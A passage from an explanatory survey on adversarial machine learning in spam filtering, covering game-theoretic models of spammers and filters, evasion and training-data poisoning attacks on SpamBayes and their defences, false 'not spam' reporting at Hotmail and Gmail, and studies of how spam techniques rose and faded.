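The usual solution to such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if each change from one message to another is either impossible or reduces the spammer's gain by the same fixed amount. Computing it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side knows. In other cases, there are too many strategies to handle. A vocabulary of ten words allows 1,024 messages, and since a filter can block or pass each one, there are 2^1,024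 possible filters. The researchers left the general question open and studied a short sequence of moves instead. The owner trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on untampered mail, the spammer finds the best disguise against it, and the owner adjusts the filter to detect that disguise.

### The cheapest disguise

The spammer has to close the gap between a blocked message's score and the threshold as cheaply as possible. Written as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which every choice is yes or no, the task is:

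minimise the total cost of the chosen changes, provided that together they lower the score by at least the gap

Each feature of the message can change only once. Choosing which features to change is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

In this invented example, the score must fall by 3.0, and the spammer has three changes to choose from.

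| Change | Fall in score | Cost | Fall per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the product's name with a synonym | 2.0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Drop a selling phrase | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Add a good word | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |

The spammer's best choice is to replace the product's name and add the good word, which lowers the score by 3.2 at a cost of 4. Picking the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost turns out to be more expensive. The spammer first adds the good word and then drops the phrase, but this lowers the score by only 2.7, which is not enough. The spammer then has to replace the name as well, which brings the total cost to 6.

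The spammer's problem looks more like the hiker's if we start with all three changes and choose which to leave out. Together they lower the score by 4.7, which is 1.7 more than the spammer needs. That 1.7 is the weight limit, and the cost saved by leaving out a change is the value of an item. Keeping the phrase instead of dropping it gives up 1.5 of the reduction and saves 2 in cost, more than any other choice within the limit.

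Dalvi and colleagues solved the problem by rounding the scores to whole units and considering the changes one at a time. Suppose the last change considered is adding the good word. Without it, the other two changes have to supply the full 3.0, at a cost of 5. Adding it costs 1 and leaves only 1.8 to supply, which replacing the name does alone at a cost of 3. The total is then 4, so the spammer adds the word. A computer stores the answers to the smaller problems and reuses them, so its work grows in proportion to the rounded gap and the number of available changes. Finer rounding can bring the answer arbitrarily close to the true minimum.

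The spammer makes the changes only if delivery is worth more than they cost. If delivery is worth 5, the disguise that costs 4 leaves a profit of 1, but a spammer who used the shortcut would find a cost of 6 and wrongly give up. If delivery is worth 3, no disguise is worth its cost, and the filter blocks the message. When every change costs the same, as when the spammer only adds words, the shortcut finds the lowest cost by adding the strongest good words first.

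### The filter's reply

Disguises don't affect the proportion of spam in the mail or the contents of legitimate messages. The only probability that the filter's owner has to recalculate is how often a given message turns up as spam:

new P(message | spam) = Σ P(original | spam), added up over every original that the spammer would send in this form

The message itself counts as one of these originals if it would have passed undisguised or if disguising it would cost too much.

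The invented filter from the first section, which has a threshold of 4.6, illustrates the sum. Suppose "meeting" and "Thursday" are the only words that spammers can add, and delivery is worth the effort of adding both. The filter receives "Cheap watches, order today" followed by the two words, and gives the message a score of 4.1. The original might have contained both words, only one of them or neither. With one or neither, it would have scored between 4.7 and 5.5, above the threshold, and the spammer would have added the missing word or words.

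Suppose also that before any disguise 5% of spam contained "meeting" and 4% contained "Thursday". The advertisement without "meeting" was then 19 times as common as the version with both words (95 ÷ 5), the one without "Thursday" was 24 times as common (96 ÷ 4), and the one with neither was 19 × 24 = 456 times as common. Adding these to the 1 for the message itself gives 500, so spammers are 500 times as likely to send this message as the ordinary filter calculated. This adds the logarithm of 500, about 6.2, to the message's score, which rises to 10.3, and the filter blocks it. The score is higher than the bare advertisement's 5.5 because every spammer with this advertisement adds the two words and hardly any legitimate sender uses all six.

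A long message has too many possible originals to list. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a message is the easiest disguise of some original, it is also the easiest disguise of every intermediate version, in which the spammer has already made some of the changes. The program can therefore start with originals that are one change away. Counting only those gives too low a total, but it was accurate enough in their experiments. In the example, the total would be 1 + 19 + 24 = 44, for a score of 7.9, still well above the threshold.

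### Results on Ling-Spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. The spammer scored 20 for each spam message delivered. In the first version, each added word reduced that score by 1, which limited the spammer to 20 added words. The second version made the deduction by character and set the limit at 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and lost 1 for each replacement. The researchers repeated every test with false positives counted as 10, 100 and 1,000 times as harmful as missed spam. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through at the lowest and highest of these settings.

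| Spammer's move | Ordinary filter (10) | Aware filter (10) | Ordinary filter (1,000) | Aware filter (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 165 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

When spammers added words, every spam message got past the ordinary filter, but the aware filter missed no more than had been missed before the attack. Synonyms fooled the ordinary filter less often, but the aware filter also recovered less of the loss, letting through 70 more spam messages than got through with no attack. The aware filter blocked only one legitimate message, in the synonym test, where the ordinary filter blocked two.

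These effects are large, but the collection is small and rather easy to classify, since linguists discussing their subject share a vocabulary that few advertisements use. The aware filter also faced exactly the spammer it was designed for, with the same costs, budget and method of choosing words.

### What each side has to know

In the model, both players know everything about each other, including the filter's weights and the spammer's costs. Dalvi and colleagues considered this unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess.

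The spammer's half of this assumption is fairly realistic. A spammer can use test messages to find the good words of a filter that adds up word weights, and a later theorem covers many other kinds of filter. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a filter's owner can learn a type of rule efficiently from labeled mail, a spammer who collects enough of the filter's verdicts can learn the resulting rule too. The verdicts are labeled examples that a rule of that type fits perfectly, so the owner's training algorithm will find it. They tested this on mail from the energy company Enron with naive Bayes and with a support vector machine (SVM), another classifier that can add up word weights. The copy of the SVM matched its original more closely, because the SVM is the better learning algorithm for the spammer as well as the owner.

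The spammer's costs are much harder for the filter's owner to find out. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, tried to estimate from recent mail how much it costs spammers to change their messages. They trained filters on old messages under different assumed costs and compared them on somewhat newer ones. The assumed cost made almost no difference on the newer messages, but it mattered a good deal on mail that came later. They concluded that the cost is difficult to estimate without labeled examples of future mail or some other knowledge of the spammer. The real cost depends partly on what a campaign earns.

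The other weak assumption is that the spammer doesn't anticipate the filter's reply. In the example, it is worthwhile for any spammer to disguise the bare advertisement "Cheap watches, order today", so according to the formula nobody sends it bare. The new probability of receiving it as spam is therefore zero, and the aware filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this helps some legitimate messages that the ordinary filter had blocked to arrive. But a spammer who works out the reply, or is too lazy to disguise anything, can also get the bare advertisement delivered. A real filter would have to allow for some spammers who don't make the best move.

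The calculation also starts from training mail that no spammer has tampered with.

### The repeated game

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides play many rounds. After each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes filter on the current filter's classifications, then designs the next disguise against this copy. The owner then calculates the best reply to that disguise. The copies performed almost as well as the originals, so the spammer was not playing against an artificially weak opponent.

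When spammers added words to Ling-Spam messages, the aware filter did considerably better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium. The filter's utility alternated between two values because the weights of the good words kept changing. Suppose spammers add "meeting" in one round. The word becomes common in spam, the next filter no longer gives it a negative weight, and the spammers switch to other words. "Meeting" is then more common in ham than in spam again, so the following filter treats it as a good word and the spammers return to it.

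Each new copy of the filter was trained only on the latest round. Training on older mail as well would probably dampen the swings, since "meeting" would still count somewhat as evidence of spam after spammers stopped using it. The researchers did not try this and listed the long-run behaviour of the game as an open problem.

### Moving first, second or together

A smaller game shows why the spammer and the filter's owner may never settle. Suppose there are two lists of good words, and the filter can neutralise only one of them. A spammer who knows which list the owner has chosen can use the other and get all the spam through, while an owner who knows which list the spammer is using can neutralise it and block all the spam. Whoever moves second wins, so whichever lists they choose, one side will want to switch.

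If both sides choose in secret by tossing a coin, half the spam gets through and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, where players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one such equilibrium. An equilibrium without random choices may not exist, and later researchers looked for the conditions under which one does.

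*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) studied a game in which the two sides move at the same time and each has its own objective. Many earlier models were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player lost, the other gained. In a zero-sum game, the filter's owner prepares for the most damaging spam possible, which is often too pessimistic. A fraudster wants money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of a provider's wish to catch spam without blocking legitimate mail.

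The mathematician Christian Kanzow found an error in the proof that this game has a single equilibrium, and the three researchers published corrected conditions in 2012. An equilibrium exists if both sides can adjust their moves by small degrees within fixed limits, their losses change smoothly and without extra dips as a message's score changes, and penalties rise steadily for larger filter weights and more drastic changes to messages. There is only one equilibrium if these penalties are high enough. In the simplest version with logistic regression, the product of the filter's and the spammer's penalty factors must be at least 1, so the less the spammer is penalized for changing a message, the more the filter must be penalized for large weights. If there are several equilibria, the filter's owner might prepare for one while the spammer plays another, and both could do arbitrarily badly.

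Because words cannot be adjusted by small degrees, the researchers converted messages into combinations of features that vary continuously, and they penalized each change by the distance it moved the message. This distance does not depend on which words carry the offer. On mail from an email provider, the spammer in the logistic regression version added about 22 words to the average spam message and deleted about 31. Changes that large would ruin some real advertisements, so the payload constraint is weaker here than in the 2004 model.

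Brückner and colleagues compared the filters by F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam. On the provider's mail, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 if the spammer changed nothing and 0.912 if the spammer played the equilibrium move. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925 in the same two cases. Preparing for an opponent therefore lowered the score by 0.033 if the spammer changed nothing and raised it by 0.013 if the spammer adapted.

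They also trained filters on 400 old messages and tested them on later mail, divided into 20 periods for each of four collections. The equilibrium version of the SVM did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 of the 80 comparisons and worse in 2. Its advantage shrank as the training set grew, and the equilibrium version could take up to 150 times as long to train. A large mail service with plenty of recent labeled messages would have less to gain.

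### Leaders and followers

Spammers often move second, because they can test a filter before they write. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. The filter's owner, as leader, works out the spammer's best reply to every possible set of filter weights and chooses the weights that do best after that reply. If the spammer has several equally good replies, the owner plans for the most harmful one.

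Such a problem, with one optimisation inside another, is hard to solve even in its simplest forms. Brückner and Scheffer made it manageable by again assuming that features vary continuously and that large changes carry a greater penalty than small ones. In one version, the spammer's loss rises in direct proportion to the score, and the best filter is an SVM that requires a wider safety margin for spam than for ham. The training spam must score well above the threshold, because the next campaign will score lower. The smaller the penalty for changes, the wider the margin has to be.

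In this model, the owner does not lose by moving first. For any set of weights, the spammer has only one best reply, apart from differences that the filter's features don't capture. The owner could announce the weights from the simultaneous equilibrium and get the same reply, and other weights may do better. This argument fails in the game with two word lists, where there is no equilibrium without random choices and the leader always loses. Moving first is therefore safe if the leader has a move that still works after the other side has seen it.

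The advantage was hard to detect on real mail. In the same kind of test over 80 periods, the best of the leader filters beat the simultaneous one significantly in 16 and lost in 14. It beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 periods and lost in 5, so preparing for the spammer's reply mattered much more than the order of moves.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reversed the order of moves. Their spammer moves first by changing the messages, and the owner then adjusts the filter to the new mail. Brückner and Scheffer objected that this makes the spammer reveal the disguise before the owner commits, which leaves the owner with an ordinary training problem. The model still describes a service that retrains after each new campaign. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues thought the owner has the advantage, because the owner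 decides which features to measure before the spammer moves.

They wanted to find out which features would still be useful once both sides had adapted. Their example is a program that flags a computer as hijacked when it sends more than a set number of emails. The hijacker can send fewer to stay under the limit, and the program's owner can respond by lowering it, but sending too few emails makes no money and too low a limit flags innocent machines. The two sides may settle at a number that neither wants to change. The owner can then judge whether the program still catches enough hijacked computers to be worth running. If it doesn't, the owner needs a different feature, because adjusting the limit further won't help.

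### Filters that choose at random

A filter owner who has to move first can still prevent the spammer from knowing which filter will check a message, by using two filters and picking one at random each time. Vorobeychik and Li calculated when this helps. In a targeted attack, where the attacker crafts one message to get past one of the filters, the owner should use each filter half the time, even if one is more accurate, because the attacker would aim at whichever one the owner used more.

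The benefit depends on how often the two filters disagree. The attack succeeds whenever the owner happens to use the filter it was aimed at. When the owner uses the other one, it fails only if the two filters disagree about the message. With Δ for the share of messages on which they disagree, the success rate is:

½ + ½ × (1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2

Two filters that are each wrong about 2% of messages can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. Two poor filters would offer more protection against this attack, but they would filter everyday mail badly. In the Enron experiments, choosing between filters at random made them harder to copy when they had learned from few messages. With more training mail, the filters became similar and the benefit faded.

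For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of messages at once, the owner should usually use the more accurate filter all the time. Such attacks do about as much damage whichever filter is in use, so the owner gains little by hiding the choice. Vorobeychik and Li classed most spam as indiscriminate and spear phishing, which is aimed at particular people, as targeted.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio put no restriction on the kind of filter and concluded instead that the defender generally has to randomise. If the attacker could predict the defender's rule, it would stay just within what the rule allowed, while a defender who could predict the attack would always catch it. They proved that the defender needs only rules that block every attack that would earn the attacker more than a threshold. The defender draws the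 threshold at random, so more profitable attacks are more likely to be detected.

The attacker's best strategy is to imitate ordinary users, but only in the more profitable kinds of behaviour. For any behaviour that the defender sometimes blocks and sometimes lets through, the two choices must be equally good for the defender, which means that:

share of attackers × how often they behave this way × value of catching one = share of ordinary users × how often they behave this way × cost of a false alarm

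Attackers therefore use each of these behaviours in proportion to how common it is among ordinary users. If they overused one, the defender would always block it.

This result does not carry over directly to spam. In the model, attackers keep their earnings even when the defender detects them, as when an app store removes a malicious app after people have installed it. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that a spam message blocked before anyone sees it earns nothing. The model would better fit messages that a service removes after delivery, when some readers have already clicked.

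### Recent tests on spam

Researchers are still developing the version in which the filter's owner moves first. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the spammer has only one best reply. In their model, the spammer generates new spam by choosing how often each word appears, and the filter trains on this artificial spam along with real mail. They used 68,338 messages from 1993 to 2007, collected for TREC, a series of evaluations run by NIST. They trained the filter on the oldest 2,000 and tested it on the rest, year by year.

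Up to 2001, the filter generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression. In later years it did better, as one would expect if the artificial spam resembled what spammers eventually wrote. From 2003 onwards it also beat the 2011 model every year with at least one of the seven amounts of artificial spam the researchers tried, but an owner would have to pick the amount in advance. Amounts equal to 5% or 7.5% of the real training spam worked best, and the largest, 25%, was the worst in almost every year. The results also depended heavily on the word frequencies from which the opponent started, and were most consistent when it started from real messages. The model doesn't limit what this opponent can write, so the artificial spam need not advertise anything.

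Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, developed a faster way to solve such problems and used it to train filters based on the 2011 model. They trained filters on each of four public collections, including Ling-Spam, and tested each filter on all four. When the training and test mail came from the same collection, modelling the game made little consistent difference to accuracy. With one type of loss function, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 96.4% on the 2006 TREC mail but fell from 97.7% to 93.7% on the 2007 TREC mail.

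The game-based filter improved on the ordinary one mainly when they were tested on a different collection from the one used for training. After training on the 2006 mail, the game-based filter classified 87.6% of Ling-Spam messages correctly, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary filter. After training on the 2007 mail, the game-based filter classified 50.5% correctly and the ordinary one 16.6%. A filter that labelled every message as spam would also score 16.6%, because that is the proportion of spam in Ling-Spam. An accuracy of 50.5% would be useless in practice too.

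A new collection contains different legitimate mail as well as different spam, so this experiment mostly measures how well a filter classifies unfamiliar messages. The newest mail in it dates from 2007.

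## Poisoning the training data: SpamBayes and user reports at Gmail

In the 2004 model, the training mail is clean, but a working filter keeps learning from what spammers send. Spammers can therefore try to distort the word counts used by the next version of the filter as well as evade the current one.

A spammer might corrupt those counts to get spam delivered or to get legitimate mail blocked. Blocking legitimate mail can also get spam read, because users who keep losing real messages go back to the spam folder or switch the filter off. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) uses "integrity attack" for an attack that lets spam through and "availability attack" for one that blocks legitimate mail. An availability attack can also target a single message, such as a rival's bid for a contract.

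### Common words and gibberish

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried to make a filter treat ordinary English words as signs of spam. They added random words to every spam message in the Ling-Spam collection, in both the training and the test mail, with two in the subject line and 100 in the body. The words came from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, meant for language learners. The precision of a naive Bayes filter, which is the share of the mail it marked as spam that really was spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1% when the filter used every word, and from 94.5% to 84.5% when it used only the most informative ones. The filter that used every word blocked about 235 of the 2,412 legitimate messages, up from about 90.

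The filter caught 99.6% of the spam before the attack and all of it afterwards, because the common words had become signs of spam. A spammer who poisons the filter this way therefore gives up on getting the advertisement delivered, and the attack works only if all the largest spammers take part. Stern and colleagues compared the spammers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, since a spammer who leaves the words out while the others include them gets more mail delivered than they do. The researchers also expected a filter with a long history of clean mail to shift very slowly, which leaves newly installed filters most at risk.

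Their preferred defence was to trust a word more if a stranger would find it harder to guess that the user writes it. The filter would move the scores of easily guessed words towards a neutral 0.5 and leave those of familiar names and words about private interests unchanged. Graham had also relied on personal vocabulary to keep spammers from finding good words.

Graham-Cumming did the opposite and diluted the evidence against spam. If "watches" occurs in 100 of the 1,000 spam messages a filter has learned, its frequency is 10%. After the filter learns 1,000 more spam messages containing only gibberish, that frequency drops to 5%, and the frequency of every other spam word also halves.

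In the experiment, each gibberish message had a body of eight random letters and the header of a real spam message, so that the filter would classify it as spam. The filter retrained on every message it received, using its own classifications as labels. Graham-Cumming mixed the gibberish into 10,075 real messages, at ratios from 10 to 100 gibberish messages for every real spam message. At the highest ratio, which added 341,700 messages, the share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. That is about 3,400 gibberish messages for each of the 101 spam messages that got through because of the attack. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Its owner could have stopped the attack by regularly deleting rare words from the database, or by not training on every message.

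Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Both experiments fit that description, but two years later a group at Berkeley found an attack that needed far fewer messages.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, the free filter that Wittel and Wu had fooled with common words. They imagined an organisation that runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose the header, and the filter always learns the message as spam. These conditions are easy to meet because the attack messages are spam.

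SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam):

raw score = share of spam with the token ÷ (share of spam with the token + share of ham with the token)

A token that has occurred in only a few messages could get an extreme score by chance, so SpamBayes pulls it towards a preset value:

final score = (*s* × preset value + *n* × raw score) ÷ (*s* + *n*)

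Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the token, and *s* determines how much the preset value counts.

To score a message, SpamBayes uses up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent statistical evidence, to get two numbers, *H* and *S*. *H* falls from 1 towards 0 as evidence for ham increases, and *S* does the same for spam. The message's score is (1 + *H* − *S*) ÷ 2, so it is near 0 when there is strong evidence only for ham, near 1 when there is strong evidence only for spam, and near 0.5 when there is strong evidence for both. By default, SpamBayes labels a message as ham up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

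The unsure band makes the attacker's job easier, because a legitimate message's score only has to rise above 0.15 for the message to lose its ham label. Some mail programs file unsure messages in a separate folder, where users must look for real mail, and others leave them in the inbox, including any spam among them. If the filter labels every message unsure, it saves users no time. Nelson and colleagues therefore considered an unsure label on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a false positive.

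### A dictionary in every message

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain an entire dictionary. Once SpamBayes has learned them as spam, it treats every word in the dictionary as more suspicious. The table shows how strong this effect is in an invented inbox of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, to which an attacker adds 101 dictionary messages. Each word in the table starts out ten times as common in legitimate messages as in spam.

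| Word | Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| invoice | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| turbine | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The attack messages make up about 2% of the spam, so every word in them now occurs in at least that share of the spam. Any word that occurs in a smaller share of the legitimate mail becomes evidence of spam, and most words in a language are that rare. The preset value offers little protection, because each of these words has occurred in more than 100 messages.

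Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on mail from the 2005 TREC collection, whose legitimate messages come from Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words in the dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet and did more damage because they included slang and misspellings that dictionaries don't list. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training mail, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of the legitimate messages. An idealised version with every possible word quickly made it label all the legitimate mail as spam.

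The 1% figure counts messages, not words. Each attack message was as long as a novel, and at 2% of the messages the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested that the filter could limit how many tokens it learns from one message. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, the attacker would need 90 messages to get the Usenet list into the filter once, and about 9,000 to match the effect of the original 101.

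### Blocking one expected message

In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block a particular message that the victim has not yet received. A dishonest contractor could send the victim spam that mentions competing firms, their products and their employees. By the time the competitors' bids arrive, the filter has learned to treat those names as signs of spam. The attack messages can be short. If bids follow a common template, the attacker can also guess much of their wording.

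The researchers picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and used an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. To simulate incomplete knowledge, they let the attacker correctly guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker succeeded 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half of the words, the success rate was 32%. These percentages are rough because the experiment used only 20 targets.

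An attacker who guesses only some of the words can still be effective, because the scores of the guessed words rise sharply while those of the missed words fall only a little. The missed words' scores fall because each attack message adds to the total amount of spam without containing those words. Graham-Cumming's gibberish diluted scores in the same way.

Nelson and colleagues showed that the dictionary and focused attacks are solutions to the same problem for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it, so an extra word cannot weaken the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's next message should include every word in the language, while one who knows its exact text needs only the words in it. Most attackers would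 know something in between, such as the jargon of the victim's trade, but the researchers did not work out the best word list for that case.

### Two defences and their costs

The Berkeley group's more successful defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail already in the collection.
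2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare their mistakes on the 50 test messages.
4. Repeat with fresh samples, five times in all, and reject the new message if it does too much harm on average.

Each dictionary message added to the training set reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two figures rejected every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The test uses only 20 training messages because one more would have little visible effect among 10,000, but it requires several small training runs for every message the filter receives. RONI also fails against the focused attack, which harms a message that has not arrived yet and may not affect the messages in the sample.

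The other defence adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so spam may still score higher than ham. The filter trains on half of its mail, scores the other half and uses those scores to adjust both thresholds. In the test, it no longer labelled any legitimate message as spam and labelled only a moderate number as unsure. But it also labelled almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail, so the owner lost most of the filtering.

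These results overturn part of Graham-Cumming's conclusion. Sending 101 messages is practical, and so is sending 300 to win a contract. The dictionary attack can still be defeated, at least in these small tests, but the researchers had no working defence against the focused attack.

Spammers nevertheless showed little interest in poisoning filters. A SpamAssassin talk in 2004 presented the common-word attack as effective, but Mason, who had helped devise it, reported in 2008 having seen no spammers use it since. A spammer who ruins a filter does all the work, while every other spammer shares the benefit. Mason's observation is weaker evidence about focused attacks, because their victims may never learn that a message is missing.

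Nelson and colleagues had also restricted the attacker by assuming that the filter learns every attack message as spam. They noted that an attacker who could get messages into the ham collection might be able to put spam in the inbox. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) added an attack on SpamBayes that did so. On webmail, anyone with an account can try this by pressing the "Not spam" button.

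### False reports at Hotmail and Gmail

In its early years, Gmail used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", together with its own automatic verdicts, to calculate a reputation for each sending address and domain, according to *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen. It immediately marked messages from sources with a very low reputation as spam. The clicks also supplied training examples for the rules that Gmail learned. But many users clicked rarely or never, and a large number hardly ever opened the spam folder to rescue a message, so there were few honest "Not Spam" reports to outweigh false ones.

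False reports let spammers send an advertisement without disguising its wording or link, because the attack changes the label instead of the message.

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several companies over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail. Microsoft alleged that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, 2010). According to the complaint, these accounts moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of their junk folders (MediaPost, *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*). An associate of Mizhen then allegedly cited the resulting statistics as proof that users wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) concluded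 that developers of filters that learn from users should expect this kind of abuse.

Limiting the number of reports per account would not have helped much. Two million accounts sending 200,000 reports a day would average one report each every ten days, which would look like normal use.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of user reports at a large webmail provider and found that bots were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Because of these votes, the provider took longer to block the spammers' network addresses. The researchers built a detector that clusters accounts by behavior instead of judging each one separately. It identified 1.1 million accounts as probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

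Bursztein (2018), writing from Google's side in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how much spam they got into inboxes, so it's unclear how well they worked.

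Laboratory tests can measure how much damage a given amount of poisoned training data does, but they cannot show whether anyone would spend resources on poisoning a real filter. Spammers used accounts for this attack and, if Microsoft's allegations are true, paid workers to help carry it out. They wanted their spam delivered, whereas the best-known experiments had mostly tried to make filters block legitimate mail. Tests on archived messages also could not have shown the effect on Hotmail employees, who, by Microsoft's own account, believed the false statistics.

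Bursztein recommends three precautions. The owner should keep any small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large share of the training data, for instance by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. Before switching to a newly trained filter, the owner should run it alongside the old one on the same mail and look for unexpected differences. The owner should also check that the new filter correctly classifies a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages. Like RONI, these last two checks measure the effects of training, but they test a whole new filter at once, which takes far less work than testing every message. Also like RONI, they can miss harm to mail that the test collection does not represent.

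People also use reports to harm others. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and advises against penalising anyone based on user feedback alone.

### Warm-up services

More recently, businesses have sold a milder form of the same manipulation to people who send unsolicited sales mail. A "warm-up" service makes its customers' accounts exchange messages automatically. According to GMass, which sells mass-mailing software for Gmail, the accounts open one another's messages, answer some of them and mark them as "not spam". This makes the sender's messages look welcome to the mail provider.

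GMass ran a network of this kind with more than 80,000 accounts at a time. It closed the network on January 31, 2023, after Google threatened to cut off its access to Gmail's programming interface. GMass was surprised that Google had taken so long to act, since warm-up systems put a load on Google's systems "in service of fooling their systems". Saleshandy, another vendor, stopped warming up Google accounts after a similar notice.

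Gmail still uses user reports, and in its policy of November 2025 Google warns senders that these reports make the filter more likely to classify their future messages as spam. Google also forbids automating Gmail in a way that deceives users. That month, its online marketplace still listed WarmInbox, a tool advertised as keeping mail out of the spam folder by simulating opens, clicks and replies.

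## What real campaigns earn and how long their tricks last

In the game models, the spammer responds to each new filter with the best available disguise and gives up only when the disguise costs more than delivery is worth. Researchers later checked these assumptions against real spam. Some tracked individual tricks through years of archived mail, others infiltrated a spammer's network, and one group bought the advertised goods to see who received the payments.

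### Tricks that died out and tricks that stayed

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb studied about three years of spam from the public SpamArchive collection, ending in January 2006. They ran SpamAssassin on more than 1.4 million messages and recorded which of 495 tests each one triggered. Each test detects one technique, so they used the share of messages that triggered it each month to measure the technique's popularity.

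For 236 of the tests (48%), the technique went "extinct", meaning its share fell to or near zero. Another 64 tests (13%) detected techniques that "co-existed" with the filter, meaning spammers kept using them even though SpamAssassin could recognise them. The curves for the other 195 tests fluctuated too much to fit either description.

Splitting or hiding words with HTML code was one of the tricks that faded. It spread in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year, which Pu and Webb attributed to filters learning to detect it. Other tricks stayed in use, including putting characters in the subject line that the email standard does not allow there.

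Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, checked both cases by running six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages from 1998 to 2010. They found that the rules against HTML tricks first appeared in the June 2004 release and took this as support for Pu and Webb. But the dates fit poorly, since the decline had begun about six months earlier. Filters that learn from examples may have ended the trick's use before anyone wrote a rule, or spammers may have dropped it for other reasons. Fawcett reports, for example, that the wave of Nigerian bank-transfer frauds subsided after the people behind it were arrested.

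The table gives some of the changes that Guerra and colleagues measured after a rule came out.

| What the rule detects | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |

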